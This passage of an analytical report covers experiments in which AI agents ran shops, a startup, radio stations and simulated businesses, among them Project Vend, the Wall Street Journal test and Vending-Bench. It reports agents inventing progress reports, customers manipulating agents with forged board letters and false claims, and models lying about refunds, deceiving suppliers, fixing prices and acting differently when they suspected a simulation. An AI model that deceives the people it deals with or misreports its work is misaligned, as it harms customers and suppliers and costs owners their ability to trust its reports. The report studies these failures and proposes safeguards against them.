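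Anthropic linked these messages to a "spiritual bliss attractor state", a drift towards spiritual language that it had described in its documentation for the Claude 4 models. The set-up may have made the drift worse. Each agent's message became the other's input, so praise led to more praise, and at night there were probably few customers to bring the conversation back to the shop's business.

HurumoAI's agents had a more mundane version of the same problem. After several of them described imaginary weekend hikes, Ratliff joked that it sounded like an off-site (a company trip) was in the making, and the agents began planning one. He told Shell Game's listeners that he left Slack for two hours and returned to more than 150 messages about it. Every message triggered the agents, so his requests to stop caused more replies. They stopped only when they had used up the $30 of credit in his Lindy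 account.

The agents got very little done in those messages. Kyle had promised a spreadsheet of possible destinations but never made one, because Ratliff had forgotten to give it a spreadsheet tool.

Bohacek solved the problem with a small program for running meetings. It let Ratliff choose the topic and the participants, made the agents take turns and ended the meeting after a set number of turns. A ten-minute meeting of four agents with eight turns cost about 40 cents, so $30 would have paid for 75 of them. The agents still wasted many turns complimenting each other's ideas.

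Anthropic instead used more aggressive prompting, which it says eventually solved some of Cash's problems, including the nightly rambling. A prompt is quick to write and lets the agents have a long conversation when they need one, but unlike Bohacek's turn limit, it works only if the agents follow it.

### Unprompted actions and invented work

Some of the agents' unprompted actions at HurumoAI looked like real initiative. When Megan received an alert about a new login to her email account, she contacted Kyle. The two agents spoke by phone, decided there had been a security breach and told everyone to change their passwords. Ratliff told Pioneers of AI that he had logged in from his own phone. He thought a human employee would first have asked whether anyone was trying to get into the account.

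Kyle also signed up on its own for a webinar about AI social agents, according to Shell Game's *Kyle vs. the World*. The agents answered spam and product updates, and sometimes replied to their own messages, because every incoming message triggered them and they were poor at judging which ones to ignore.

The agents also reported work they had not done, which is more serious for a business. They would phone Ratliff without warning to describe the day's progress, some of which they had completely invented. He told Scientific American that about 10 per cent of what they told him was made up, though this was an impression rather than a count. At that rate, a manager who received 20 reports a day would get about two false ones, and would probably need to check most of the 20 to find them.

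When an agent made up a milestone, it saved the milestone in its memory summary and later found it listed alongside real events. Newser's *Startup Founder Goes All-In on AI Workers, Chaos Ensues*, a summary of an essay by Ratliff, reports that both imaginary progress and imaginary backstories entered the agents' memories this way. A simple remedy would be to save only events that other software had recorded, such as a sent email or a new file.

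Kyle also made up details about itself in public. When Ratliff told it to create a LinkedIn profile, it combined its real work at HurumoAI with "hallucinated events from his nonexistent past", as Ratliff wrote in WIRED's *LinkedIn Invited My AI 'Cofounder' to Give a Corporate Talk-Then Banned It*. Kyle gained more than 300 connections, and Ratliff thought most, but not all, of them knew it was an AI. LinkedIn's marketing department invited Kyle and Ratliff to speak to over 500 employees by video. The next day, LinkedIn banned Kyle because its terms do not allow bots.

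### A human intern with an AI supervisor

HurumoAI also hired a person, Julia, for a part-time contract job in social media. An AI agent interviewed the candidates by video, and all of them knew they would be working with AI agents. Megan became Julia's supervisor. Ratliff stayed in the background, so Julia dealt only with AI agents.

Ratliff said that Julia seemed comfortable with this, even interested, but Megan supervised her badly. Megan forgot things Julia had just told her and promised to send material that never arrived. When Julia said she had finished a piece of work, Megan believed her and praised her, even if Megan could not find the work afterwards. Julia was paid for very little work. Ratliff told Pioneers of AI that he did not know whether Julia had taken advantage of the agents or had reasonably stopped trying in a workplace full of false statements.

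The agents also had trouble with dates. After Julia left the company, Megan wrote to tell her that Monday was a holiday, although the holiday had been two weeks earlier. That message was part of the reason HurumoAI rehired Julia.

Megan and Cash made similar mistakes as supervisors, although Ratliff's co-founders used ChatGPT's model and Cash used Claude. Cash approved most of Claudius's requests for leniency, and Megan accepted Julia's reports without proof. Ratliff blamed developers for training chatbots to please people, which is close to Anthropic's explanation. Both explanations are untested opinions, and Megan's mistake also has a simpler cause. HurumoAI did not require a link to each published post before paying for the work, so Megan had nothing to check.

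## How customers and staff exploited the AI managers

Exploitation here means using persuasion, false claims or unlawful proposals to get an AI manager to act against its employer's interest. Ordinary haggling does not count. A shop may have good reason to take 10 per cent off a slow-selling drink, but not to give it away because a customer asked politely.

Most of the detailed cases come from Project Vend. Anthropic added no special defences against manipulation in either phase, so Claude had little more than instructions and business tools to protect it.

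### Discounts and free goods

In the first phase, Anthropic's staff used Slack to talk Claudius into issuing many discount codes. Other customers then used those codes to bargain down prices Claudius had already quoted them. Claudius also gave some goods away, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube.

Claudius offered Anthropic employees a 25 per cent discount. One of them pointed out that employees made up 99 per cent of its customers, so the discount applied to almost everyone. Claudius agreed and, after more discussion, announced that it would simplify its prices and drop discount codes, but it was offering the codes again within days.

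Suppose Claudius bought a drink for $2 and sold it for $3. A 25 per cent discount would cut the price to $2.25 and the profit from $1 to 25 cents. The shop would have to sell four times as many drinks to earn the same amount, which is unlikely in an office with a fixed number of employees and free drinks nearby.

Claudius refused requests for dangerous goods. But refusing a discount meant disappointing a customer to protect the shop's money, and Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful made this harder.

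Andon Labs' agents at other sites commonly gave discounts even when their instructions explicitly forbade it, according to the company's *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Reminding an agent of its profit goal and asking it to consider whether its plan was feasible helped keep it on track. The reminder may have worked because it was recent, since a rule at the start of a long text may influence an agent less than a customer's message at the end.

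Some requests had no immediate financial cost. Anthropic's staff persuaded Claudius to end all its messages with a particular emoji or sign-off. At another Andon Labs machine, a customer asked the agent, which later offered a Cybertruck for $1, to include a trust score and a business score in every message. This in effect gave the agent a new target, and Andon Labs noted that it seemed far more focused on raising those scores than on profit.

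### Claims about past promises and votes

A customer could also get money from Claudius by lying about an earlier conversation. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests its models, said in CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* that one of his staff had tricked Claudius out of $200 by claiming it had already committed to a discount. The shop lost about the same amount in its entire first phase, although Graham did not say when the trick took place. Such scams were common in Claudius's early days.

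Lies about earlier conversations work well on an agent with a limited context window, because it may have lost details that the customer remembers. A shop could prevent this by saving every price quote in its order system and honouring only saved quotes, so the agent would not need to judge whether a customer was honest.

Claudius was also careless with votes. It held an election to name the chief executive that became Seymour Cash. Anthropic reports that an employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg", and a colleague claimed that their whole part of the organisation had voted for it. Claudius believed this without evidence. The colleague then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", and Claudius announced that Mihir had won the job of chief executive, apparently because it confused choosing the executive's name with choosing the executive.

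Lukas Petersson, one of Andon Labs' founders, gave Latent Space a somewhat different account, in which an employee convinced Claudius that the vote was about who should be chief executive, then got his friends to vote for him. Petersson said the man resigned the next day, whereas Anthropic wrote that the project's overseers had to take control back and give it to Cash. Anthropic's account is probably more reliable, since Petersson was telling a funny story from memory months later. Neither Petersson nor Anthropic mentioned any decision that the human chief executive made.

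Petersson also described a customer who claimed that every Apple employee had voted for his suggested name, which brought its total to 164,000 votes. Claudius called this revolutionary for democracy. A small program that counted one vote per Slack account would have rejected both this claim and the one for "Big Dawg".

An agent running one of Andon Labs' machines created its own board of directors, with a trusted customer as chairman. The board had no legal standing, but an agent that treats such a board as real may obey its chairman.

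### The offer of a security job

In the second phase, an employee told Claudius that several people had taken goods from the refrigerator without paying. Claudius asked which items were missing so it could message the thieves and demand payment, although it did not know who they were. It then asked the employee to become its security officer and began negotiating an hourly wage.

Another staff member pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone and that its offer of $10 an hour was well below California's minimum wage. Claudius backed down and said the job would need the chief executive's approval anyway.

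The employee who reported the thefts may not have been trying to exploit Claudius, which came up with the guard job by itself. But someone who wanted money from the shop could have made up the same report. An eight-hour shift guarding the refrigerator at $10 an hour would have cost the shop $80 a day. At a 40 per cent margin, that is all the gross profit from a day that just met Cash's sales target.

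A public business that let an agent make such offers would also have a legal problem. An applicant might reasonably take the offer as the company's own, and the company would have to withdraw it or pay a lawful wage. The agent needs a list of the kinds of agreement it may make, and software that blocks any others.

### The onion contract

A product engineer at Anthropic asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash welcomed the idea and proposed 400 pounds for $260. The price of $0.65 a pound was the middle of one supplier's range of $0.50 to $0.80. The engineer would buy the onions directly in January, and he and the shop would settle any difference from the contract price in money.

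If *P* is the price per pound in January, the shop would owe the engineer:

400 × (*P* − 0.65)

When the result is negative, the engineer owes the shop.

| January price per pound | Payment |
|---|---|
| $0.50 | The engineer pays the shop $60 |
| $0.65 | Nobody pays |
| $0.80 | The shop pays the engineer $60 |
| $1.05 | The shop pays the engineer $160 |
| $3.15 | The shop pays the engineer $1,000 |

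The shop could gain at most $260, and only if onions became free, while its possible loss had no limit. A rise in the onion price to $3.15 was unlikely, but it would have cost the shop as much as Claudius's starting balance in the first phase.

The contract was a poor deal for the shop even if $0.65 was the best forecast of the January price, because the shop would only break even on average and charged no fee for taking the risk. But $0.65 was a current price, and a customer who asks to fix the price of onions may have reason to expect a rise. The deal also had no margin, despite Cash's 50 per cent minimum.

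Another employee then told the agents that the contract would break the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 American law. Cash cancelled the plan and apologised. Anthropic writes that the Act bans contracts of this kind, but the statute refers to onion contracts made on or under the rules of a board of trade (an organised exchange), so a court might not apply it to a private deal in an office. The deal could still have broken other rules on derivatives.

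Neither agent had checked the law before agreeing to the contract, and Cash's apology doesn't show that it checked afterwards. It may have accepted the second employee's warning as readily as it had accepted the first one's idea. The warning happened to be useful, but a false warning about a rule could have stopped a good sale in the same way.

### The Wall Street Journal newsroom test

By late 2025, Anthropic's staff were losing interest in tricking Claudius, and the company had taken the experiment to the Wall Street Journal, where journalists could test the first-phase and second-phase systems in a place Anthropic did not control. According to WBUR's *Letting an AI bot run a vending machine* (2025), Joanna Stern, the newspaper's technology columnist, led the test, and Anthropic lent the machine.

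According to Wilkins in *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*, Claudius started with $1,000 and took requests on Slack. At first a person had to approve each order, but later Claudius could place orders of up to $80 by itself.

Claudius initially told one journalist that it would not order a PlayStation 5 under any conditions. It became easier to persuade after about 70 journalists gained access to the channel. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, exchanged about 140 messages with Claudius and persuaded it to make everything free for two hours as an economic experiment. Another journalist then convinced it that charging for goods broke the newspaper's rules, and prices fell to zero again. Claudius also ordered wine, a live fish and the PlayStation it had refused to buy.

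A journalist got free snacks for the Journal's office by citing a made-up newspaper rule, much as an Anthropic employee in the onion case had saved the agents from a bad contract by mentioning a law. Claudius would have needed to look up the rule or ask someone responsible for it to tell the two claims apart.

Cash eventually stopped the free promotion. Long responded with forged documents in which the board suspended Cash's powers and all profit-making sales. Cash resisted for a while, then gave in, and Claudius made everything free again. The newspaper ended the test after three weeks.

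Adding a chief executive helped only until someone claimed to outrank it. Cash's only information about the chain of command came from text, so a false document could change whom it treated as in charge. In Fama and Jensen's terms, earlier customers had attacked decision management, and Long attacked decision control. A safer system would accept the board's orders only through a channel that customers cannot write to.

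Wilkins reports that Claudius ended about $1,000 in debt. This could mean that its balance was $1,000 below zero, in which case the shop had lost about $2,000 including its starting money, or that the shop had lost $1,000 in total. Graham still described the result as "enormous progress", but neither he nor Wilkins gives separate figures for the two versions of the system, so readers cannot judge how much the newer one had improved.

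It is also unclear how well the test's results apply to newer models. Wilkins describes the model as Anthropic's most advanced, but according to Globes the first agent there ran on the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Cash belonged to the second phase, so the forged documents probably worked on the newer system. The first free-for-all was more likely a failure of the older one.

A PlayStation 5 costs several hundred dollars, far above the $80 limit. Unless the limit failed, a person must have approved or placed that order. The limit applied only to purchases, but much of the damage came from goods Claudius gave away. If the checkout software had blocked any price below cost, Claudius could not have given away the stock, no matter how many messages the journalists sent.

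PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (July 2026) repeats the story of the PlayStation and the fish but adds no new evidence about what happened.

### Why more customers meant more trouble

The change after about 70 journalists joined the channel has a simple partial explanation. If each attempt to trick an agent succeeds with probability *q*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

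1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Suppose that *q*, the chance that a single attempt to trick the agent succeeds, is 2 per cent. If five people each try once, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 per cent. With seventy people it is 76 per cent, although the agent is no easier to trick.

Real attempts are not independent, because customers can see on Slack what worked for others. An agent that has made one exception may also treat it as a precedent, as Claudius did with its discount codes. One success can also benefit everybody, as when Long persuaded Claudius to make everything free and the other journalists did not have to persuade it themselves.

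### Whether these customers were a fair test

Anthropic's staff and the journalists had little at stake as customers in these tests. They knew they were taking part in an experiment and weren't expected to pay for the damage. A customer in an ordinary shop is unlikely to write 140 messages to get free chips. Andon Labs accepts that its deployments are somewhat less realistic because people at most sites try to fool the agents several times a day.

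For this reason, the tests probably exaggerate how often ordinary customers would exploit an AI manager. They are less informative about people who would do it for a living. A business open to the public also deals with people who profit from deceiving it, and effort worth $58 is worthwhile if the reward is a PlayStation. A method that works once can also work at every other shop that uses the same agent.

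Some of Anthropic's staff tried to make larger gains by buying gold bars from Claudius below the market price. If a bar is worth $4,000 and the shop sells it for $3,900, the buyer can resell it for a profit of almost $100. The buyer has reason to keep buying bars, whereas someone who persuades Claudius to give away chips only wants a few bags.

A swindler would also have kept quiet about the minimum wage and the onion law, which Anthropic's staff pointed out to Claudius. But a swindler could be prosecuted for forging a board document, a risk Long did not face because the test was authorised.

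People also fall for false invoices and forged orders from head office. Neither Anthropic nor the Journal ran the same tests on a human shopkeeper, so the results can't show that Claudius was easier to deceive than a new employee. A new employee probably wouldn't believe that 164,000 people had voted in an office poll, but might well obey a convincing forged letter from the board.

### Tests of newer models in 2026

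Andon Labs reported in 2026 that its newer agents were harder to exploit. Axel Backlund, its other founder, told Latent Space, without giving figures, that Claudius now ran on the latest Sonnet model and was generally better at avoiding prices that were too low. Cash needed to restrain it less and worked on new projects instead.

Some outside evidence comes from Lichtenberg's account of a test before a Fortune conference in June 2026. Andon Labs provided an agent called Vendo to buy supplies for attendees, and about 25 of the magazine's editors and reporters tried to make it fail. Vendo refused to order firearms, marijuana or edible insects. One editor used Claude to forge a letter on the hotel's letterhead, with the names of senior Fortune staff, telling Vendo to treat a request as official, but Vendo rejected that too.

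The false letter makes this the closest comparison with the Journal's test, but the two requests may have been very different. Petersson said he was relieved that it was not so easy to get illegal goods from an AI. If the letter was a request for illegal goods, Vendo could have refused for that reason alone, without recognising the forgery. Even Claudius refused dangerous goods in 2025. A harder test would use a false letter to request something legal but costly, such as free supplies for everyone at the hotel.

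Vendo had more trouble with the number of requests than with dishonest ones. It lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods barely arrived in time. Someone who wanted to harm a business could exploit this by sending dozens of ordinary requests at once.

The Fortune article does not name Vendo's model or say how many attempts were made, and one demonstration could not establish a low failure rate anyway. If an agent gave in to one attempt in 500, a test with 25 attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of finding no failure. At three attempts a day for a year, the chance of at least one failure would be 89 per cent. To measure progress, Andon Labs could give old and new models the same several hundred dishonest requests, mixed with honest ones, such as orders for edible insects, which are legal.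 The honest requests would show whether an agent avoids fraud only by refusing everybody, which would make it useless as a shopkeeper.

One of the Fortune journalists also asked Vendo to shut itself down and hand control to a human, and it refused. The refusal was right because a customer should not be able to close a business with a message, but it would have been wrong if Andon Labs had made the request. To respond correctly in both cases, Vendo needs a reliable way to identify who is writing.

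## The goals the AI managers were given and the goals they pursued

Customers talked Claudius into giving goods away, although its instructions were to make a profit. In later simulations, newer models with a similar instruction went too far in pursuing profit, withholding refunds, lying to suppliers and fixing prices with competitors.

### Instructions, dispositions and measures

An AI manager's instructed goal is the one in its system prompt. For Claudius, that goal was to make a profit without going bankrupt. The instructions that Anthropic published did not cover how to weigh profit against pleasing a customer.

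A disposition is a tendency a model acquires in training, such as readily agreeing to requests. The model has the same dispositions in every job, whatever the system prompt contains.

A measure is a number the system tracks while it works, such as Seymour Cash's targets of 100 sales in a week and none at a loss. Claudius could have met both targets by selling 100 drinks at cost, but it would have made no profit. Only Cash's separate rule about a 50 per cent margin would have prevented this.

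### Whether helpfulness training made Claudius generous

Anthropic had earlier suspected that helpfulness training led Claudius to give discounts. By December 2025, it suspected that the training also caused many of the agents' other problems. It said the agents made business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice, but it reported no controlled test of the idea.

The rival explanation is that Claudius had poor tools and a poor memory. Forgetting should cause mistakes in both directions, including overcharging, while helpfulness should cause mistakes mostly in the customers' favour. Most of the reported mistakes did favour customers. This supports Anthropic's suggestion only slightly, because customers complain about prices that are too high but not about prices that are too low.

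Helpfulness does not explain why Claudius passed up $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru. Accepting would have pleased the customer and made a profit.

A better test would present the same pricing decision in four ways. Suppose a drink costs the shop $2 and normally sells for $3. In some trials a customer asks to buy it for $1.80, and in others the agent sets a price with no customer present. The agent can see the $2 cost in half the trials of each kind.

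| | Cost hidden | Cost visible |
|---|---|---|
| A customer asks for $1.80 | Both explanations predict sales at a loss | Only helpfulness predicts sales at a loss |
| No customer is present | Only poor tools predict sales at a loss | Neither predicts sales at a loss |

In the second phase of Project Vend, Claudius had customers and could always see what it had paid for its stock, yet Anthropic still observed the same eagerness to please. This is some evidence for the helpfulness explanation. But better prompts reduced the unwise discounts, so instructions could counteract that eagerness.

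A helpful model's behaviour also depends on whom it tries to help. Claudius worked for the shop's owner but spent much of its time talking with customers. If training teaches a model to please whoever is writing to it, customers benefit at the owner's expense. The same tendency may have made Luna, which runs Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, lenient with its employees. When no customer is pressing for a favour and the instructions stress the owner's profit, a helpful model might instead treat customers harshly.

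### Vending-Bench and its results in 2025

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether language models could keep doing a simple job over a long period. In the simulation, an agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to run a vending machine with 12 slots. It finds wholesalers through web searches, orders by email and waits a few days for delivery. A second agent, standing in for a human helper, stocks the machine, collects cash and sets prices on the first agent's instructions.

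Another language model, GPT-4o, wrote the suppliers' replies using real information about the companies. A formula took the place of customers. For each product, GPT-4o chose a reference price *P*₀, a base level of sales *b* and a price elasticity *ε*, which measures how strongly sales react to price. In a simple form, before random noise, daily sales at price *P* are:

*b* × [1 + *ε*(*P* − *P*₀)/*P*₀] × *d*

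Here *d* combines the effects of the weekday, month, weather and variety of products. Suppose a drink costs the shop $1 and has a reference price of $2, base sales of 10 a day and an elasticity of −1.5, with *d* equal to 1. At $2 the machine sells 10 drinks for a profit of $10. At $1.60 it sells 13, but the profit falls to $7.80. An agent that judged prices by the number of drinks sold would choose the lower price.

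Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. Backlund and Petersson also had one person do the task once, for five hours. The score was net worth, which included cash and unsold stock valued at wholesale price.

| | Average net worth | Worst run | Average units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,217.93 | $476.00 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | $906.86 | $369.05 | 831 |
| Human (one run) | $844.05 | $844.05 | 344 |
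| GPT-4o mini | $582.33 | $420.50 | 473 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373.36 | $264.00 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | $335.46 | $265.65 | 258 |

GPT-4o mini sold 129 more items than the human but ended with $262 less because its prices were too low. The simulated customers never asked for a discount, so a tendency to please them is an unlikely explanation. The result shows that a model can underprice goods for other reasons, but not that Claudius did.

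The worst failures often began when an agent tried to stock the machine on the morning of the supplier's expected delivery date, before the goods had arrived. Instead of checking again later that day, Claude 3.5 Haiku concluded that the supplier had cheated it and sent daily threats, eventually demanding $30,926.50 within one second. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its starting money. In its worst run, o3-mini wrote out the names of its tools instead of calling them, and did nothing useful for about 1,300 messages.

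Backlund and Petersson examined whether these breakdowns occurred because the agents' memory was full. Each agent normally received only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, plus whatever it looked up in its notes. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after it reached that limit. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the memory filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. Without Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling long before its memory was full, the correlation is about 0.81.

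More convincingly, they tested the effect directly by giving GPT-4o mini a memory of 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens, and the agents with more memory did worse. A longer memory alone might therefore not have helped Claudius, but a clear record of what each item cost still could have.

Some runs with GPT-4o mini had no $2 daily fee, which should have made the business easier. Sales did not rise, and the agent seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day instead of selling.

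### Vending-Bench 2 and the current scores

The models in the first test are now obsolete, and Andon Labs has replaced the test with Vending-Bench 2, which lasts a simulated year. In the new version, suppliers may quote unreasonable prices, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The agents also have better tools for notes and reminders.

The score is now the bank balance at the end of the year, and the new instructions tell the agent that only this balance matters. Under the old rules, unsold stock also counted towards the agent's net worth. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best run under those rules, the agent kept ordering goods while unsold stock piled up in storage.

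Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added three models to the results in late September. Each model ran six times, while the main leaderboard figures are averages of five runs.

| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
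| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |

The record has risen by about $822 a month, according to Andon Labs, but Claude Opus 5.5 earned less than the older Opus 5. Andon Labs once estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000 in a year, roughly four times what GPT-6 Astra made.

The best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and find good prices by bargaining or changing suppliers. GPT-5.1 did badly at this. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, it once paid a supplier that turned out to have closed, and it bought soda at $2.40 a can.

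A bank balance does not show how an agent earned the money. *AutoVend* (2026), which covers five other recent simulations of shops and online stores, notes that final results alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. Andon Labs also reads the agents' messages and reasoning, and it found the misconduct there.

### Lies, unpaid refunds and price-fixing

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it had the highest score, about $8,017. Andon Labs, quoted in Inc., found that the model lied to customers about refunds and to suppliers about exclusivity. It offered one customer a $3.50 refund and then decided not to pay. Claude World reports that the model listed "refund avoidance" among its successes in its review of the year and estimated that it had saved hundreds of dollars this way.

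If the model saved $400, that was about 5 per cent of its profit, so cheating customers was not the main reason for its high score. But the model had little reason to pay refunds in the simulation. Andon Labs says that sales depended on things like the season, weather and price, and does not mention the shop's reputation. In a real shop, if a customer who bought a drink every week at a profit of $1 stayed away for a month over an unpaid $3.50 refund, the shop would lose more than it had saved.

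Suppliers were a more common target. According to Claude World, Opus 4.6 got a 40 per cent price cut by telling a supplier that it bought only from that company, although it had also ordered from competitors. In Andon Labs' September tests, Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 followed a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Some human buyers also bluff about other offers, but keeping goods without paying for them is more serious because the supplier has already lost money and may not know it.

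The models deceived one another in Vending-Bench Arena, a version of the test in which several agents run machines at the same location and can exchange emails. In a game described by Inc. Russia, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that no one sell drinks that cost $1.50 for less than $2.15. After the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14. Claude Opus 5, whose water sales fell to zero overnight, matched the price the next day. Sol then complained to the simulation's management and demanded a penalty for Opus 5, although Sol had broken the agreement first.

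Sol's price cut was profitable while it lasted. If the three machines sell 30 bottles of water a day between them, each sells 10 at $2.15 and makes a profit of $6.50. If one charges $2.14 and takes all the sales, it makes $19.20. When the others match its price, each makes $6.40. The agreement would have kept prices high for customers, so its collapse was good for them, even though a lie caused it.

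Opus 5 proposed or joined price agreements in all six Arena games. It broke 11 agreements with competitors, while Sol broke two and the third model, Kimi K3, broke one. These totals do not show which model was least reliable, because a model that makes more agreements has more chances to break them. Opus 5 also started a wholesale business and offered competitors discounts if they charged the retail prices it wanted. It never lied directly to customers, but it ignored complaints from people who were entitled to refunds.

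Misconduct has risen and fallen across successive models. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, largely stopped the deceptive negotiation and power-seeking seen in earlier Claude models, but both returned in June with Fable 5, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 10 per cent of the time. The three models tested in September did not fix prices, though all three deceived suppliers.

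The instructions may have caused some of this misconduct. In at least some runs, Andon Labs told the model to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, which a person might also take as permission to ignore the usual rules. Andon Labs could test this by adding an instruction to deal honestly and obey the law. If the misconduct stopped, the original wording probably caused much of it. If it continued, the model would be breaking an explicit rule to make money.

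### What the developers' own documents report

Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on testing and safety, with each major model. Andon Labs was the only outside evaluator with its own section in the card for Mythos Preview, according to Latent Space.

Anthropic's figures for Opus 5 look better than Andon Labs' results. According to TechFeed, Anthropic reported less deceptive behaviour than in its other recent models and an overall misalignment score of 2.3, lower than the scores for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Five days later, Andon Labs published its account of broken agreements and ignored refunds. Both sets of results can be correct, because Anthropic averaged over many kinds of conversation, and a model can be honest in most of them but lie when it is competing for money.

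Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 and earned less, but not necessarily because it was more honest. Petersson, in a post listed by Backlist, wrote that the system card for Opus 4.8 explained the lower score and that one cause was weakness against adversarial agents. That weakness would reduce a model's earnings whether or not the model cheated anyone itself.

### Whether a suspected simulation changes behaviour

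The models in these tests often knew that they were in a simulation. This could make them behave worse, because lying to a made-up supplier harms nobody, or better, if they expect the tester to punish misconduct. The results may therefore exaggerate or understate how badly the same models would behave in a real business.

*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs' post about that model, reports signs of both effects. The belief that no real person would suffer could help the model justify bad behaviour. At other times it cited possible penalties, and it declined to fix prices because that was risky and "probably against the rules". The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused because "ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains from collusion". A model that avoids misconduct only to avoid punishment may not do so when nobody seems to be watching.

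According to NeuronFeed, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", and then pursued it as "market stabilization". Its conduct is therefore harder to excuse as only playing a game. A model's stated reasons may not cause its actions, but Fable 5 clearly had the relevant rule available.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) cautions that the simulation does not prove Opus 5 would behave the same way in a live business. According to Inc. Russia, Petersson answers that people can usually tell a game from real life, but nobody has yet shown that current models can.

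Andon Labs could test this by running the same shop with different amounts of evidence that it is simulated. Some runs could include obvious signs, such as suppliers who always reply overnight, and others real product pages and realistic delays. If the rate of lying changed with the number of signs, that would be evidence that suspecting a simulation affects how often the model lies. Comparing runs where the model mentions a simulation with runs where it does not would provide weaker evidence, because the model may mention a simulation only to justify cheating it has already decided on.

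### Four radio stations with the same brief

Andon Labs also gave four models a much vaguer goal. In Andon FM, each one ran its own internet radio station around the clock, with $20 to start. Shimabukuro (2026) describes the goal as developing a personality and making money. The agents bought music, planned programmes, spoke between songs, answered listeners and tracked their audience figures.

By May 2026 the stations had been running for about five months. Radio Online's *AI-Run Radio Experiment Reveals Distinct Personalities* gives their names and models.

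| Station | Model | Reported behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Frequencies | Claude Opus 4.7 | Political protest and attempts to quit |
| Backlink Broadcast | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Cheerful accounts of tragedies, paired with pop songs |
| Grok and Roll Radio | Grok 4.3 | A slow start, confusion and repetition |
| OpenAIR | GPT-5.5 | Probably quiet, poetic programmes |

O'Brien reported in *AI radio hosts demonstrate why AI can't be trusted alone* that Claude tried to start a revolution on air. SWLing Post (2026), a site for radio enthusiasts, quotes Business Insider's report that Claude tried to quit on the grounds that broadcasting around the clock was unethical. The site also carried a complaint that Grok's station kept playing the same two-minute version of the Beatles' "Yesterday".

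Android Authority's *Gemini, Claude, and ChatGPT were asked to run a radio station* (2026) described Gemini's habit of matching tragedies with pop songs. A summary of Petersson's *Four AI models ran autonomous radio stations for five months* describes one station that produced quiet, poetic material, another that fell into ritual chanting, and a third that began overusing corporate jargon. The quiet station was probably GPT's, since the reports of trouble concern the other three.

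The brief made drift likely. It required a personality but did not describe it, so an agent could treat almost any habit as progress, and it did not rank personality against money. If an agent could see its earlier broadcasts, it would also be likely to repeat phrases it had used often, as Claudius and Cash did in their all-night messages.

The differences between the stations may not reflect stable differences between the models. Each developer had only one station, so luck could explain some of the differences. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 after the experiment began, so Claude's station must also have changed models partway through. Running three stations per model, with the same version throughout, would show whether Claude regularly turns to protest.

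### GPT-4o as head of a simulated car company

In an earlier and more direct test of AI as a chief executive, researchers connected with Cambridge Judge Business School compared GPT-4o with 344 people in a computer game from February to July 2024. The Lowdown Blog (2024), which reprinted text from the researchers' *Harvard Business Review* article, describes the participants as students at Central and South Asian universities and senior executives at a South Asian bank. Each player ran a car company in a simplified model of the American car industry, based on real data about sales, prices and the effects of Covid-19.

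Entrepreneur reported that players had to maximise the company's market value and avoid being fired by a virtual board for as long as possible. GPT-4o outperformed the human participants on profitability and market share, according to Cambridge Judge Business School, and was also strong in product design. But it coped badly with unpredictable shocks, and the board fired it. Hamza Mudassir, one of the researchers, told Business Insider that the model was not very good at handling abrupt changes or changes that required a new way of thinking.

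The same strategy can lead to both high profits and early dismissal. Suppose one player spends everything on growth and earns $12 million a round, while another keeps a reserve and earns $10 million. If each round carries a 10 per cent chance of a severe shock, a player has a 59 per cent chance of avoiding one for five rounds but only a 12 per cent chance over 20. With no reserve to absorb a shock, the first player will usually earn more in a short game but be dismissed during a long one.

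The article's title, *AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs*, goes further than the experiment, because the human players were students and bank executives, not car-company chief executives, and the game left out most of the work of persuading staff, unions and investors. The researchers disclosed that their own education company had developed the game. They did not recommend replacing chief executives, and heise online's *AI as boss* reports that they emphasised AI could not substitute for a human one. GPT-4o is now several generations old, so the result is of historical interest and does not measure current models.

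### Three gaps between a goal and an agent's conduct

An AI manager can fail to pursue its goal, pursue another goal in its place, or pursue the right goal by improper means. The owner of a small shop would notice each problem in a different way and need a different remedy.

| Gap | Example | What the owner would see | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
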